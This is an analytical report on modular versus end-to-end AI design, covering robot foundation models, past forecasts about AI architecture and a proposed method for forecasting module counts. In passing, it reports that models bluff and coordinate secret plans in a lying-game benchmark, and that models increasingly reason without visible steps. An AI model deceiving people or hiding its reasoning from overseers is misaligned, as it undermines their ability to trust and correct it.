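NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) introduced a robot network whose vision-language and movement parts learned together, with only the language layers frozen. Within a few months, NVIDIA changed its approach for N1.5, freezing the whole vision-language model and training only what came after it. In NVIDIA's tests on a real humanoid, N1.5 followed spoken-language commands far more reliably than N1. Both versions put some fruit on a plate, but N1.5 was much more likely to choose the fruit that the person had named. With new objects and no extra training, N1.5 succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 0% for N1.

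NVIDIA changed other things too, including the vision-language model itself, so freezing may not account for most of the improvement. But Physical Intelligence took a similar step. It kept the new movement layers' gradients from reaching the language model, because those layers start out random and their early gradients can damage what the model has already learned. The language model still learned about movement by predicting movements as text in the same training run.

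*Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) warns of the same problem in models that began as video generators, where adding parts that produce actions can badly weaken the model's ability to handle unfamiliar scenes. The case for joint training assumes that there is enough data for the final objective to improve on what was there before. A model that learned about the world from billions of pictures and sentences can easily get worse at understanding it when trained on a few thousand hours of robot recordings.

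Oddly, this raises the count from one network, or nearly one, in GR00T N1 to two in GR00T N1.5, even though N1.5, like Flamingo, has no designed interface between its two networks.

### Does the upper level help?

The best-designed test comes from Physical Intelligence. Its researchers had π0.5 tidy kitchens and bedrooms, and varied only where the written commands came from. The full model, which wrote its own commands, did best, beating even a version in which a person chose them. A version that was trained on such commands but didn't use them on the robot came second. A version that had never seen them did clearly worse, and one that got its commands from GPT‑4 did worst. This suggests that much of the benefit came from what the network learned from the commands during training, and could remain if the robot ran without them.

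Hi Robot gives more support to the split. It followed complicated requests better than a single-level model trained on the same data, and about 40% more accurately than the same system with GPT‑4o as the planner. In both tests, a planner trained for the robot beat a more general model. GPT‑4 and GPT‑4o are old now, and a current model would presumably do much better.

Academic results are mixed. *H-VLA* (2026) describes a robot model that first predicts a few key positions and then fills in the motion between them. Removing the first step, so that the second predicted every movement directly, reduced performance in two of three test settings. In *ProGAL-VLA* (2026), replacing a language-model planner with a simple program that pulled the key words out of the instruction kept most of the gains, because the planner had mainly been tidying up the wording.

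The lower level may also ignore the plan. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) attributes this to the fact that the lower level usually receives the images and the instruction as well. If the plan goes to the left-hand shelf in every training example with the instruction "put away the cup", the lower level can learn "cup means left" and get a perfect training score without using the plan. If the planner later chooses the right-hand shelf because the left one is full, the arm may still go left. The plan appears as an interface on a diagram of such a system but controls very little, so a person who reads it to check what the robot will do gets false reassurance.

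The largest gain comes from a test of GR00T 2, which NVIDIA announced in November 2026. A robot had to assemble three kinds of toy, with 100 attempts at each. According to 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, the movement model succeeded 71 to 84 times per toy on its own, and 97 or 98 times with a reasoning model supervising it. The reasoning model checks progress and, if a part falls on the floor, can call other tools to deal with the problem before assembly continues.

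Retrying alone could explain a gain of this size. If single attempts succeed 84% of the time, detecting each failure and trying once more raises success to 1 − 0.16² ≈ 97%. Starting from 71%, two more tries give about 98%. This is a good reason to have an upper level, since a robot that detects its mistakes is much more useful than one that doesn't. It is weaker evidence that detecting them takes a second network, because there is no comparison with a single model trained to recognize that it has dropped something and start again.

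### The leading systems of 2026

GR00T 2 is a world action model. A vision-language-action model predicts only the robot's next movements, but a world action model also predicts the video the robot's cameras will record as it moves. GR00T 2 makes both predictions in one network. When a robot pushes a plug into a socket, for example, the network predicts the path of the arm and what the plug will look like when it touches the socket.

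The main attraction is the training data. A recording of a person plugging in a lamp contains no robot motor commands, so it is of little use for training a network to predict them, but it is a good example for training one to predict what happens next in a video. *ZimaBlue* (2026) points out that the network can learn from every change between frames, and that it can start with what it already learned from ordinary video.

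Generating good video takes a lot of computing, so a robot that has to generate the next second in detail before each movement will react late. The same paper adds that many of these models predict video and movement over the same short period, although it is more useful to predict the scene seconds ahead and correct the motors within milliseconds. *Video Prediction Policy 2* reduces the delay from generating video by compressing its video generator, which normally refines a picture over many steps, into one that needs a single step. It still gets its next goal from a separate vision-language planner, which turns an open-ended request into explicit subtasks.

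On 50 tasks that the robot had not done before, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) gives a more favorable measure, reporting that the model completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. With one demonstration per task, the success rate was 71%, and with five it was 95%. Five demonstrations take under three minutes to record.

Figure has kept its two levels of networks and added a third. *Introducing Helix 02* describes the new network, System 0, which sits below the other two and keeps the whole body balanced. It has 10 million weights and sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. Figure trained it entirely in simulation, on more than 1,000 hours of human movement, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++.

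Figure calls Helix 02 a single neural system. By this report's rules, it has two networks, up from one in Helix, because Figure trained System 0 separately and System 0 gets its instructions as joint positions, a format that people chose. Helix 02 is therefore more modular than Helix, but it is also more fully learned, because engineers wrote much less of it. A robot running Helix 02 unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, with 61 actions and no human help.

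The next version, Helix 2.5, came out in September 2026 and was tested in 30 homes that the robot had never seen. It succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%) at tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). The robot had practised these chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new, but the scoring was strict. Half-made beds earned no credit, and any safety intervention counted as a failure.

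Helix 02 had started from an existing vision-language model. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that Helix 2.5 started from random weights and learned first from Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people doing everyday things. The same network without that first stage succeeded 9% of the time, though Fox's *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (2026) reports 8%. The comparison shows that the recordings helped a great deal, but not that they are better than starting from a vision-language model, because the 9% version had neither.

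Google DeepMind still uses two models, one for reasoning and one for movement. In July 2026 it released Gemini Robotics 2, which added whole-body control, and a new reasoning model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the reasoning model as much better at using tools and coordinating several robots. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the next movement model in November. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid moved metal brackets from bins into containers in the order the line needed. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports a success rate of 96%, with the reasoning model tracking the job and the movement model controlling the arms and hands. Google didn't publish the number of attempts or the pace of work, both of which would matter to a factory.

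General language models have started to control robots without a movement model. In simulated tests that 易 reports, GPT‑6 Astra with an agent scaffold completed 74.8% of the tasks in the RoboLab‑120 benchmark, outperforming several specialised robot models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on 42 two-armed tasks, up from 27.6% for the previous version. But GPT‑6 Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds to choose each action, enough time for Helix's lower network to issue about 3,700 actions.

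If that delay shrinks, a general model might take over the lower level too. For now it looks more like a strong candidate for the upper one. NVIDIA built GR00T 2 so that an outside agent can call it through a programming interface, run skills in sequence and recover from errors. In November 2026, OpenAI closed its separate robotics research team and moved the staff into the group that builds its main models. Physical Intelligence published a new general model in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), and since October it has rented out its latest models over the internet. Robot makers can upload their own recordings and get back a tuned model (Physical Intelligence, *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). This is a bit like the market for replaceable parts that engineers hoped modular design would create, except that the part on sale is nearly the robot's whole control system.

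### What people still write by hand

Neural networks now handle perception and most of the planning, and hand-written code remains mainly near the motors. GR00T 2 Turbo, a lighter version that runs on the robot itself, needs about 124 milliseconds to predict its next actions, so it can make only about eight predictions a second. A faster whole-body controller carries out those actions and keeps the humanoid standing between predictions.

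Such a controller can be a learned network, as System 0 is, or a set of equations. Either kind is likely to stay separate from the movement network above it for some time. A learned controller trains best on huge numbers of simulated falls, which require accurate physics but not realistic images, whereas the movement network needs realistic images and can mostly ignore balance. OpenAI divided Dactyl in 2018 for the same reason.

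AI agents may also bring code back into robotics. Docca describes a new style of robotics in which general AI agents write readable programs for robots to run. If an agent writes a short program that looks for a cable, moves above it, lowers the gripper and checks the grip, the robot is again using something close to the classical chain. The interface count would mostly omit this structure, as it did with the tools that GPT‑6 Astra built for its maze game.

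### Are robot data too scarce?

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that end-to-end learning faces a "100,000-year data gap", roughly the time a person would need to read the text that trains a large language model. A training set of 15 trillion tokens is about 11 trillion words, which would take some 87,000 years to read at 240 words a minute without a break. Robots have no comparable source of data. Operating a robot by remote control produces one hour of data per hour of work, simulation is much better at walking than at handling objects, and ordinary video doesn't record forces.

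Goldberg's answer was what he called good old-fashioned engineering. He argued that companies should first use classical, modular methods to make robots reliable enough for customers to pay for, then collect data while the robots work and use it to train an end-to-end system. Self-driving cars followed roughly this route, with the advantage that every human driver produces usable data.

Most replies since then have been larger datasets. GR00T 2 learned from about 403,000 hours of first-person video, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of data from remote-controlled robots. The total is about 50 years, or 0.05% of Goldberg's 100,000-year gap. Figure's Index grows by 35 minutes of recordings every second, or 2,100 years of recordings per year. At a constant rate, it would reach 100,000 years in about 48 years. If the rate doubled every year, it would get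 there in the sixth year.

An hour of video isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, though, so it is more useful to measure how much robots improve as data grows. NVIDIA reports that increasing the human video used to train GR00T N1.7 from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled its average task completion. For GR00T 2, more human video raised average progress on 72 real tasks from 50% to 70%. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes robots that learned to navigate cluttered homes from human video alone. Goldberg seems to have been right that robots have far less data than language models, but he may have overestimated how much of the gap they need to close.

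In *Sporks of AGI* (2025), Sergey Levine, who led the 2015 study and later co-founded Physical Intelligence, objected to such substitutes for real robot data. He compared human video, simulation and hand-held grippers to a spork, which works badly as both a spoon and a fork. He argued that to learn from both human and robot hands, a network may have to ignore the differences between them and so lose detail it needs. He favoured large amounts of real robot data, with the substitutes as a supplement. GR00T 2's results fit this fairly well. Human demonstrations alone got it to 65% on one chemistry task, while a few minutes of data from the right robot raised its average across the 50 new tasks from 40% to 95%.

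Rodney Brooks raised a different objection in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), arguing that more video won't help if it is the wrong kind of data. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and people rely on them to button a shirt or find a key in a pocket. Brooks added that famous end-to-end successes, such as speech recognition, depended on decades of work on capturing and preparing the signal before it reached a network, and that nobody has done that work for touch.

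His point is still mostly unanswered. Helix 02 has fingertip sensors that can detect three grams, and Figure showed it picking out a single pill and pushing exactly 5 millilitres from a syringe, but gave no success rates. The chores in the 30 homes depend much less on touch. A 56% success rate is also far too low to be useful, because a robot with that rate at each of three independent chores would finish all three about 18% of the time.

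The shortage of robot data helps explain the present designs. A developer with little data will want to reuse a model trained on the web and add a small network for movement. But this split may well outlast the shortage, because more data won't make a very large model run 1,000 times a second.

### The counts from 2015 to 2026

| System | Date | Network count | Interface count |
|---|---|---|---|
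| Classical chain | Before 2015 | 0, or 1 with a learned detector | 3 |
| Levine and colleagues' network | April 2015 | 1 | 0 |
| Dactyl with cameras | 2018 | 2 | At least 1 |
| SayCan | April 2022 | At least 3 | At least 3 |
| RT‑2 | July 2023 | 1 | At least 1 |
| Hi Robot | February 2025 | 2 | At least 1 |
| Helix | February 2025 | 1 | At least 1 |
| GR00T N1 | March 2025 | 1, or 2 if its frozen layers count separately | 0, or 1 with a separate body controller |
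| π0.5 | April 2025 | 1 | At least 1 |
| GR00T N1.5 | May 2025 | 2 | 0, or 1 with a separate body controller |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 with its reasoning model | September 2025 | At least 2 | At least 2 |
| Helix 02 | Early 2026 | 2 | At least 1 |
| Helix 2.5 | September 2026 | At least 1 | Unknown |
| GPT‑6 Astra with an agent scaffold, in simulation | October 2026 | At least 1 | At least 1 |
| GR00T 2 with a reasoning model | November 2026 | At least 2 | At least 2 |
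| Gemini Robotics 2.5 with its reasoning model | November 2026 | At least 2 | At least 1 |

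## Whose predictions about modular and end-to-end AI have held up?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah probably has the best record. He predicted that structured systems, built from parts with designed roles, would come first on each task, and that end-to-end systems would replace them once there was enough data, computing power and model capacity. Structured systems would then be used for harder tasks. Much of the history of machine translation, chatbots and game-playing agents fits this pattern. Two other predictions have held up poorly: that specialised systems would supply most AI services, and that end-to-end reinforcement learning would make little difference. Few of these forecasts came with a deadline or a numerical test, so most of the verdicts involve some judgement.

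### Comprehensive AI Services

Shah's forecast began as a response to Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which general capability comes from many task-focused services, such as translation or engineering design. One of these services develops new services. AI agents are one kind of product, and progress doesn't depend on them. One heading reads "Broad capabilities are best built by composing well-focused competencies".

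Taken as a forecast in 2019, this implied a growing number of specialised networks, but a single language model took over translation, summaries, programming help and conversation. In 2023, Drexler acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services and had not anticipated anything close to language models. He argued that his abstract framework still fitted because developers can adapt one general model to many limited roles.

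This defence is reasonable, but it makes the model much harder to refute, because nearly any outcome fits if one network in twenty roles counts as twenty services. Judging the forecast separately on networks and interfaces is clearer. It did badly on the number of networks and much better on the number of interfaces. Drexler also expected AI systems to speed up AI research without any system having to modify itself. ASI-Arch and the team of 16 AI researchers, which design and test new networks, are good examples of this.

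In his 2023 update, Drexler thought it very likely that the best general language systems would use several models, even for tasks that mainly involve language. The GPT‑5 router made this true of ChatGPT in 2025. ChatGPT with GPT‑6 Sol still uses several models, but mostly because of cost and safety, since one model now handles both easy and hard questions. Drexler also expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models. GPT‑Live and the reasoning models that supervise robots fit that description well.

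### Ngo's objection to designed modules

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied to Drexler in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* on 12 January 2019, after several conversations with him. Ngo accepted that advanced AI might be modular. But he thought that requiring people to specify, or even understand, each module's role and connections would be "very uncompetitive" compared with letting training determine them. He used the essay itself as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while writing it, and he couldn't see how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the essay.

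Ngo was largely right about the work that happens inside a model. XiaoIce's designers built separate components for a user's intent, mood and topic, while ChatGPT's developers left all of that to training. Ngo also argued that if many services need similar abilities, it is more efficient to combine them in one system that can learn new tasks quickly. General language models have shown that he was right about this too.

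The objection is weaker for tools. People still specify how a model calls a search engine or sends a task to a sub-agent, and the leading systems use these connections constantly. Text makes a good interface because it constrains little. Designers choose the format of a search request, but training determines what the model searches for and when. Training can determine much less when the interface is a mood label with a few possible values.

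Ngo did agree with Drexler that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. He suggested that one way this could happen was for deep learning to master tasks with plenty of training data without learning to reason in general. That mechanism now looks wrong, because individual models can reason across many subjects.

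### Barnett's reassessment

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher and forecaster, revisited Drexler's model in 2023 and said it did not account for foundation models, which let many tasks share the cost of one training run. He expected a few companies to supply the best base models, and most important AI systems to be modified versions of them. He thought specialised versions would survive where a smaller model could do the job more cheaply.

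This prediction has held up well. OpenAI serves free users with a smaller model, and Hi Robot and GR00T N1 started from general vision-language models. Helix 2.5 is an exception because Figure trained it from random weights, though still with one broad first stage of training for many chores.

Barnett also credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs rather than one huge system acting as a unified entity. A critic replied that copies of GPT‑4 share the same weights and memories, so there were only a handful of AIs. Barnett answered that the copies didn't plan together or pursue common goals. Both descriptions were accurate, because the copies count as one network but have interfaces with each other only when designers connect them, which was still unusual in 2023. The two discussed a bet but didn't agree on terms. Teams of agents have since become more common.

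### Shah's crossover point

In 2019, Shah thought structured systems would arrive sooner and need less computing power, but a single general agent would beat them at most tasks once someone could build it. About two years later, he claimed more precisely that each task has a crossover point, a level of data, computing power and model capacity above which an end-to-end system does better, at least on the kinds of input it was trained on. Below that point, which is higher for harder tasks, the structured system usually wins.

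An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Let *C* be the amount of computing power, and assume that data and model capacity grow with it. The error rates are:

structured system: 0.10 + 0.4/√C

end-to-end system: 2/√C

The structured system learns quickly because its designers have already divided up the problem, so the part of its error that training can remove is small. But 0.10 of its error never goes away, perhaps because an interface drops information that later parts need. The two systems are equally good when

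2/√C = 0.10 + 0.4/√C,

which gives √C = 1.6/0.10 = 16 and C = 256. Now take a harder task, on which the end-to-end system's error is 4/√C. To keep the example simple, the structured system's error stays the same. The curves then cross when √C = 3.6/0.10 = 36, or C = 1,296.

| Computing power | Structured system | End-to-end, easier task | End-to-end, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
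| 256 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| 1,296 | 11.1% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| 4,096 | 10.6% | 3.1% | 6.3% |

If *C* starts at 64 and grows fourfold each year, the end-to-end system catches up on the easier task after one year and on the harder one after about 2.2 years. During the 14 months in between, the modular system is behind on the easier task but still ahead on the harder one, so which system an observer sees winning depends on the task they follow.

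The result depends heavily on the error that never goes away. If designers improve the interface and halve that error to 0.05, the first crossover moves from 256 to 1,024. If they remove it, the structured system stays ahead at every level of computing power. So the better design for a task depends mainly on whether the interfaces lose information that more training can't recover. This helps explain why developers replaced the chain of voice models, which lost the speaker's tone in the transcript, but kept giving language models calculators, which return exact answers, and search engines.

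### What the crossover implies for module counts

The number of modules used for any one task should fall when the best system passes the crossover point, but the average across all tasks may not, because people keep attempting harder tasks.

Suppose a structured system has five networks and an end-to-end system has one. If end-to-end systems lead on three of ten tasks and structured systems lead on the rest, the leading systems average (3 × 1 + 7 × 5) / 10 = 3.8 networks. A year later, end-to-end systems lead on six of the ten, and the average falls to 2.6. But if structured systems have also begun to do ten new tasks, the average across all twenty is (6 × 1 + 14 × 5) / 20 = 3.8, the same as before, even though three tasks have become much less modular and none has become more so. A forecaster therefore has to choose the set of tasks before counting networks.

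A commenter suggested to Shah a middle course, in which a translator, a keyboard's autocorrect and several text classifiers could all use one language service and send their errors back to improve it. Shah broadly agreed that systems could fall between the two extremes, but expected the service's internal representation to become harder for people to understand. Waymo's jointly trained driving modules are a similar compromise. Under the network count, the jointly trained parts of such a system would be one network, even though a diagram would show several modules.

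### Does the pattern fit what happened?

The clearest shift from modular to end-to-end, and one of the quickest, came on the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT‑5.6 Sol needed the Schema scaffold to do well on them in July 2026, but less than two months later GPT‑6 Astra got a near-perfect score without a special scaffold. In casual conversation, the end-to-end model DialoGPT did worse than modular chatbots, but the much larger Meena did better.

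In May 2022, DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Shah saw little significance in putting many tasks into one agent if it did most of them worse than specialised systems and could do nothing new. He would have been more interested if someone could draw an arrow on a picture and have a robot carry out the movement. He still expected agents to combine language, vision and robotics eventually, and RT‑2, which came 14 months after Gato, was a good example.

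One weakness of Shah's account is that it deals only with how well systems perform, while developers also care about speed, cost and safety. GPT‑Live's separate model for slow thinking and OpenAI's outside safety checks are examples. In these cases, developers may always use more than one network, even if a single network can do the whole task.

The other weakness is that Shah's account is hard to refute without numbers. Whenever a modular system stays ahead, a supporter can say the task hasn't reached its crossover point yet. A fair test would name the task and record the best structured and end-to-end results each year. The evidence would count against Shah if the structured system's lead held steady or grew while data, computing power and model capacity increased enormously, or if single networks were often the first to succeed on new, hard tasks.

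The board game Stratego, in which players can't see the identities of each other's pieces, is a partial counterexample. DeepMind's DeepNash reached expert level in 2022 with one network and no search during play. Ataraxos, the system that finally beat the best human players, is more structured. It uses a second network to estimate the identities of the hidden pieces, so that its search can concentrate on plausible positions. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that it beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to 1, with 4 draws. In this case, a structured system overtook a single network. A larger single network may overtake Ataraxos in turn, but that prediction needs a date before it can count in Shah's favour.

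### Would a single network match Cicero?

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. In November 2022, Meta announced Cicero, a modular system that played Diplomacy online against people. One part predicted the other players' moves and planned Cicero's own. A language model with 2.7 billion weights then wrote messages to fit the plan, and filters removed bad messages. According to *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Cicero scored more than twice the average of the human players and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

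Two writers disagreed online about what this meant. One said that Cicero's success supported hybrid designs at least as well as it supported larger networks, because its designers had assembled several specialised engines by hand. The other pointed out that the components were themselves large networks, and expected bigger and often simpler systems to surpass such hybrids within a few years. The second writer also thought the extra parts weren't very important, since the elaborate filters removed only 15.5% of messages.

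The second writer also argued more generally that people can always add parts to the best single network and get a better system for a while. A winning hybrid is therefore little evidence of the long-term trend, and it is more useful to ask which approach improves faster. The same reasoning applies to the claim that the best results now come from compound AI systems.

A single network has since beaten Cicero at Diplomacy without negotiation. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained DipLLM, a language model that chooses orders for one army or fleet at a time. In games where one agent faced six copies of another, DipLLM won 22.3% of the time across a range of opponents and Cicero won 20.5%, with neither using search. Against six copies of Cicero with search, DipLLM still won more than the one game in seven expected of an equally strong player.

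DipLLM used one network in place of several when it ran, but its training depended on the older approach. The data came from games played by DipNet, an earlier Diplomacy program, and a search algorithm estimated how good each move was. People also chose to split each turn into separate decisions. Against six copies of DipNet, the model won 25.2% of games with this split and, even after training, none without it.

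The evidence on the full game is less settled. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) showed that general language models could negotiate and play complete games without special training. Larger models did better, but the models played against six copies of a small language model, Devstral-Small, so the results can't be compared with Cicero's. The scaffold also helped by listing every legal move and finding the nearest enemy units. When Devstral-Small itself played as France, more aggressive instructions raised its wins from 3 games in 10 to 9 in 10.

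Two things suggest that a current general model would do well. Duffy and colleagues cite the 2024 analysis as evidence that Cicero won mainly through better strategy, and DipLLM has already matched Cicero's strategy. General models have also become good at deception. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes models that bluff and carry out secret plans together in the game Blood on the Clocktower, though they still have limits in long-term strategy. The second writer's forecast therefore looks right for the silent game and likely right for the full one. A match between Cicero and a current general model, with negotiation, would settle the question for the full game.

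### Decomposition or end-to-end reinforcement learning?

In 2023, two people well known in AI safety disagreed about the future of language model agents. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that splitting a task among sub-processes almost never worked better than a good prompt. He cited AutoGPT, a popular early agent, as a scaffold that didn't work. He expected developers to do more end-to-end reinforcement learning in complicated environments, and expected this to make a big difference.

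Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thought that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference. He expected models to improve mainly by imitating the steps of human reasoning and combining them. He predicted that the gap would grow between a model's immediate answers and what it could do by writing out its reasoning, using tools and splitting tasks into parts. He also gave a 50% chance that one way of splitting tasks, in which each sub-process sees only part of the information, would obviously help about as much as written reasoning had.

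Habryka was right about reinforcement learning. OpenAI used it to train models to reason and use tools, and it produced some of the largest gains of the following years. But it also widened the gap Christiano had predicted, because the trained models do much better when they have time to think and can use tools.

The 50% forecast is harder to judge because it left open whether the systems being compared would use equal amounts of computing. Anthropic's team of research agents is this kind of decomposition, and it beat a single agent, but it used far more tokens, so the extra computing may explain most of its advantage.

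They also disagreed about whether people could still follow what the models were doing. Christiano expected that models trained end to end would keep using steps that people could at least superficially understand, and would use tools through human interfaces. Habryka expected written reasoning to become a less faithful guide as models did more of the work internally. Tool use has gone largely as Christiano expected, but the UK AI Security Institute has found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible steps, which supports Habryka's prediction about reasoning.

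Another participant cited Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, as a case where scaffolding clearly helped, since Voyager performed worse when its developers removed parts of the scaffolding. This participant agreed that an agent trained end to end could do better. But training is expensive, so someone will often build a clumsy scaffold that does the job first. This adds an economic reason for Shah's pattern.

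### Two forecasts with clearer terms

Forecasts about network architecture have been easier to specify. The AI researcher Jonathan Frankle bet fellow researcher Sasha Rush that a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Traders in *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market on the same terms, have put the chance at 64%. One trader gave up betting against transformers after concluding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

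Aldred and elifland asked the same question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The forecast rose from 72% in an early reading, with 13 forecasters, to 90% and then to 98% by late 2025, with 19 forecasters. In June 2026, TheSequence's *Transformers or Not?* (2026) still called the transformer the reference architecture for serious AI because it improves so reliably with more data and computing power. With less than four weeks left, Frankle looks almost certain to win. The main risk is a dispute over wording, since it is unclear how much of a transformer's attention a hybrid design can replace and still count as "Transformer-like".

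The other question, Barnett's *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* on Metaculus, has no fixed date. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means roughly a system that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. In about October 2024, the median of 267 forecasters was 95%, but the mean was 84.8%. A sceptical minority can produce such a gap, for example if four-fifths of forecasters said 95% and the rest averaged 44%. The question remains open, though deep learning's progress since then makes the median look more reasonable than the mean.

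*For the Record*, from early 2023, makes a contrary forecast that the first superintelligent AI won't use deep learning in any component. Even a few neural network layers for processing images would prove the forecast wrong, although using deep learning to help design the hardware would not. This forecast is also still open, but every leading system described here uses deep learning.

Answering either of these architecture questions would tell us little about modularity. A transformer and a single network of some other design both have a count of 1 and 0, and an AGI assembled from a thousand specialised networks would still be based on deep learning. The questions are useful here mainly as examples of how to write a forecast. The bet has a deadline and a threshold, while Shah, Drexler and Christiano mostly left readers to decide what would count as a correct prediction.

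| Forecast | Date | What would count against it | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler: many task-focused services | 2019 | One network provides most services | Wrong about networks, largely right about roles |
| Drexler: general language systems use several models | 2023 | A leading assistant runs on one network, including its safety checks | Right for ChatGPT |
| Ngo: human-specified modules are uncompetitive | January 2019 | Designed reasoning modules beat trained ones at similar cost | Right about reasoning, less so about tools |
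| Barnett: a few base models, adapted to many tasks | 2023 | Developers train most leading systems separately for each task | Mostly right |
| Shah: end-to-end systems win past a crossover point | 2019, refined about two years later | Structured systems keep their lead as data and computing power grow | Mostly right about performance |
| Simpler, larger systems will surpass Cicero | 2022 | Cicero still beats the best single networks | Right without negotiation, open with it |
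| Habryka: end-to-end reinforcement learning makes a big difference | 2023 | Only small gains from such training | Right |
| Christiano: a 50% chance that decomposition helps as much as written reasoning | 2023 | Little gain when budgets are equal | Unclear |
| Frankle: transformers still lead | Due 1 January 2027 | Another architecture leads most language benchmarks | Almost certainly right |
| Metaculus: the first AGI uses deep learning | About October 2024 | An AGI based on something else | Open |
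| *For the Record*: no deep learning in the first superintelligence | Early 2023 | Any deep learning component | Open, but unlikely |

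## How could module counts be forecast year by year to 2030?

A forecast of a module count needs a named system, a date and a rule for cases where a company keeps its design secret. No one seems to have published a forecast of module counts for any kind of AI system. A few prediction markets cover related questions, and the wording of those questions is more useful here than the odds.

### What the nearest published forecasts measure

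Manifold's *Will Transformer-Based LLMs Make Up ≥75% of Parameters...* concerns the most capable general AI system on 31 December 2029. It resolves "Yes" if transformer language models hold at least three-quarters of that system's weights. Six traders have put the chance at 47%. One huge transformer with a dozen small classifiers around it would meet this condition, and so would twenty separately trained transformers, so we will learn little from the result about the number of parts.

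The market's rules cover many awkward cases. They count every expert in a mixture-of-experts model, add up the weights of several language models and ignore databases. But the market resolves "No" if nobody can establish the number of weights, which leading companies rarely publish. Traders who were 85% sure that the condition would hold, but only 55% sure that anyone could prove it, would put the chance of "Yes" at 0.85 × 0.55 ≈ 47%. The price may therefore depend as much on what companies disclose as on how they design their systems. One trader called the market "super unclear" and asked whether YouTube's recommendation system, which may have far more weights than any language model, counts as general AI.

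Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer* handles secrecy differently, by relying on how the developers describe or market the system if the public can't determine its architecture. This guarantees an answer, but the answer may be based on marketing claims. If the system has several models, only the one that does most of the reasoning and planning counts, so this rule excludes the extra networks that a module count is meant to include.

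The question closest to modularity is in Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)*, where traders gave a 45% chance that at least three major labs would release public "multi-LLM agentic reasoning models" before 2027. The short wording makes it unclear whether several copies of one model would qualify. The counting rules used here treat those copies as one network with many interfaces.

### A question for each domain

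The three questions below use the network count because interface counts depend too much on how many agents a developer chooses to run. The team of 16 AI researchers used fewer networks than ASI-Arch but had at least 48 interfaces, while ASI-Arch had at least 9.

Each question is about the number of networks that can be confirmed from public documents, because the true number may never be disclosed. Judges have until the following 31 March to settle the count as of 31 December. Metaculus plans to resolve its question about transformers one day after the date it covers, which is enough time to read a leaderboard but not to wait for a late technical report.

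For chatbots, forecasters predict how many networks can answer or check a typed message in the chat service of the company whose model leads the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The count applies to the default setting of the main paid plan. Judges base it on the company's system cards, help pages and developer documents. They include fallback models but not separate voice and image models. If the company mentions safety classifiers without giving a number, they count as one. If it doesn't identify the models that answer users, the judges move to the next company on the index. They cancel the question if three companies fail to identify these models.

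Forecasting questions are often tied to an outside index. Metaculus asked 109 forecasters to predict what the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index would be on 31 August 2026. But an index can change. The research group Epoch AI announced a new statistical method for its Epoch Capabilities Index on 4 November 2026. The question should therefore specify the ranking as published on 31 December, even if Epoch later revises it.

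For architecture search, the question to forecast is how many networks the year's best published search used. A search is eligible if its paper names its models and its developers tested the winning design with at least 1 billion weights and gave every network in the comparison the same computing budget. The best search is the one whose design improved most on the strongest human-designed network in that comparison. The count is taken from the paper and its code. If no search qualifies, the previous year's winner is used again.

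For robots, forecasters predict how many networks run in the best general-purpose system, including any reasoning model that supervises it and any learned controller for the whole body. Robots have no common benchmark, so three roboticists with no stake in the companies choose the system. They rank those with results from at least 100 real-world trials on new tasks or in new places, then pick the highest-ranked one whose developers have described its networks in a technical report, model card or developer guide.

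A panel costs more than a single judge, but it is harder to accuse of favouritism. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027...* asks whether that model will resemble a transformer, and the person who wrote the question decides which model is the most capable. Traders therefore have to predict that person's judgment as well as the technology.

### A model of absorption and arrival

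Suppose a system has one main network and *N* extra ones. Over time, developers merge some extras into the main network or drop them, and they add others for new tasks, lower costs or safety. Let *m* be the yearly rate at which each extra disappears, and *a* the yearly rate at which new ones arrive. The expected number of extras then changes at the rate

dN/dt = a − mN.

If there are many extras, losses exceed arrivals and the number falls. If there are few, it rises. The two balance when N = a/m. Starting from N₀ extras, the expected number after *t* years is

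a/m + (N₀ − a/m)e^(−mt).

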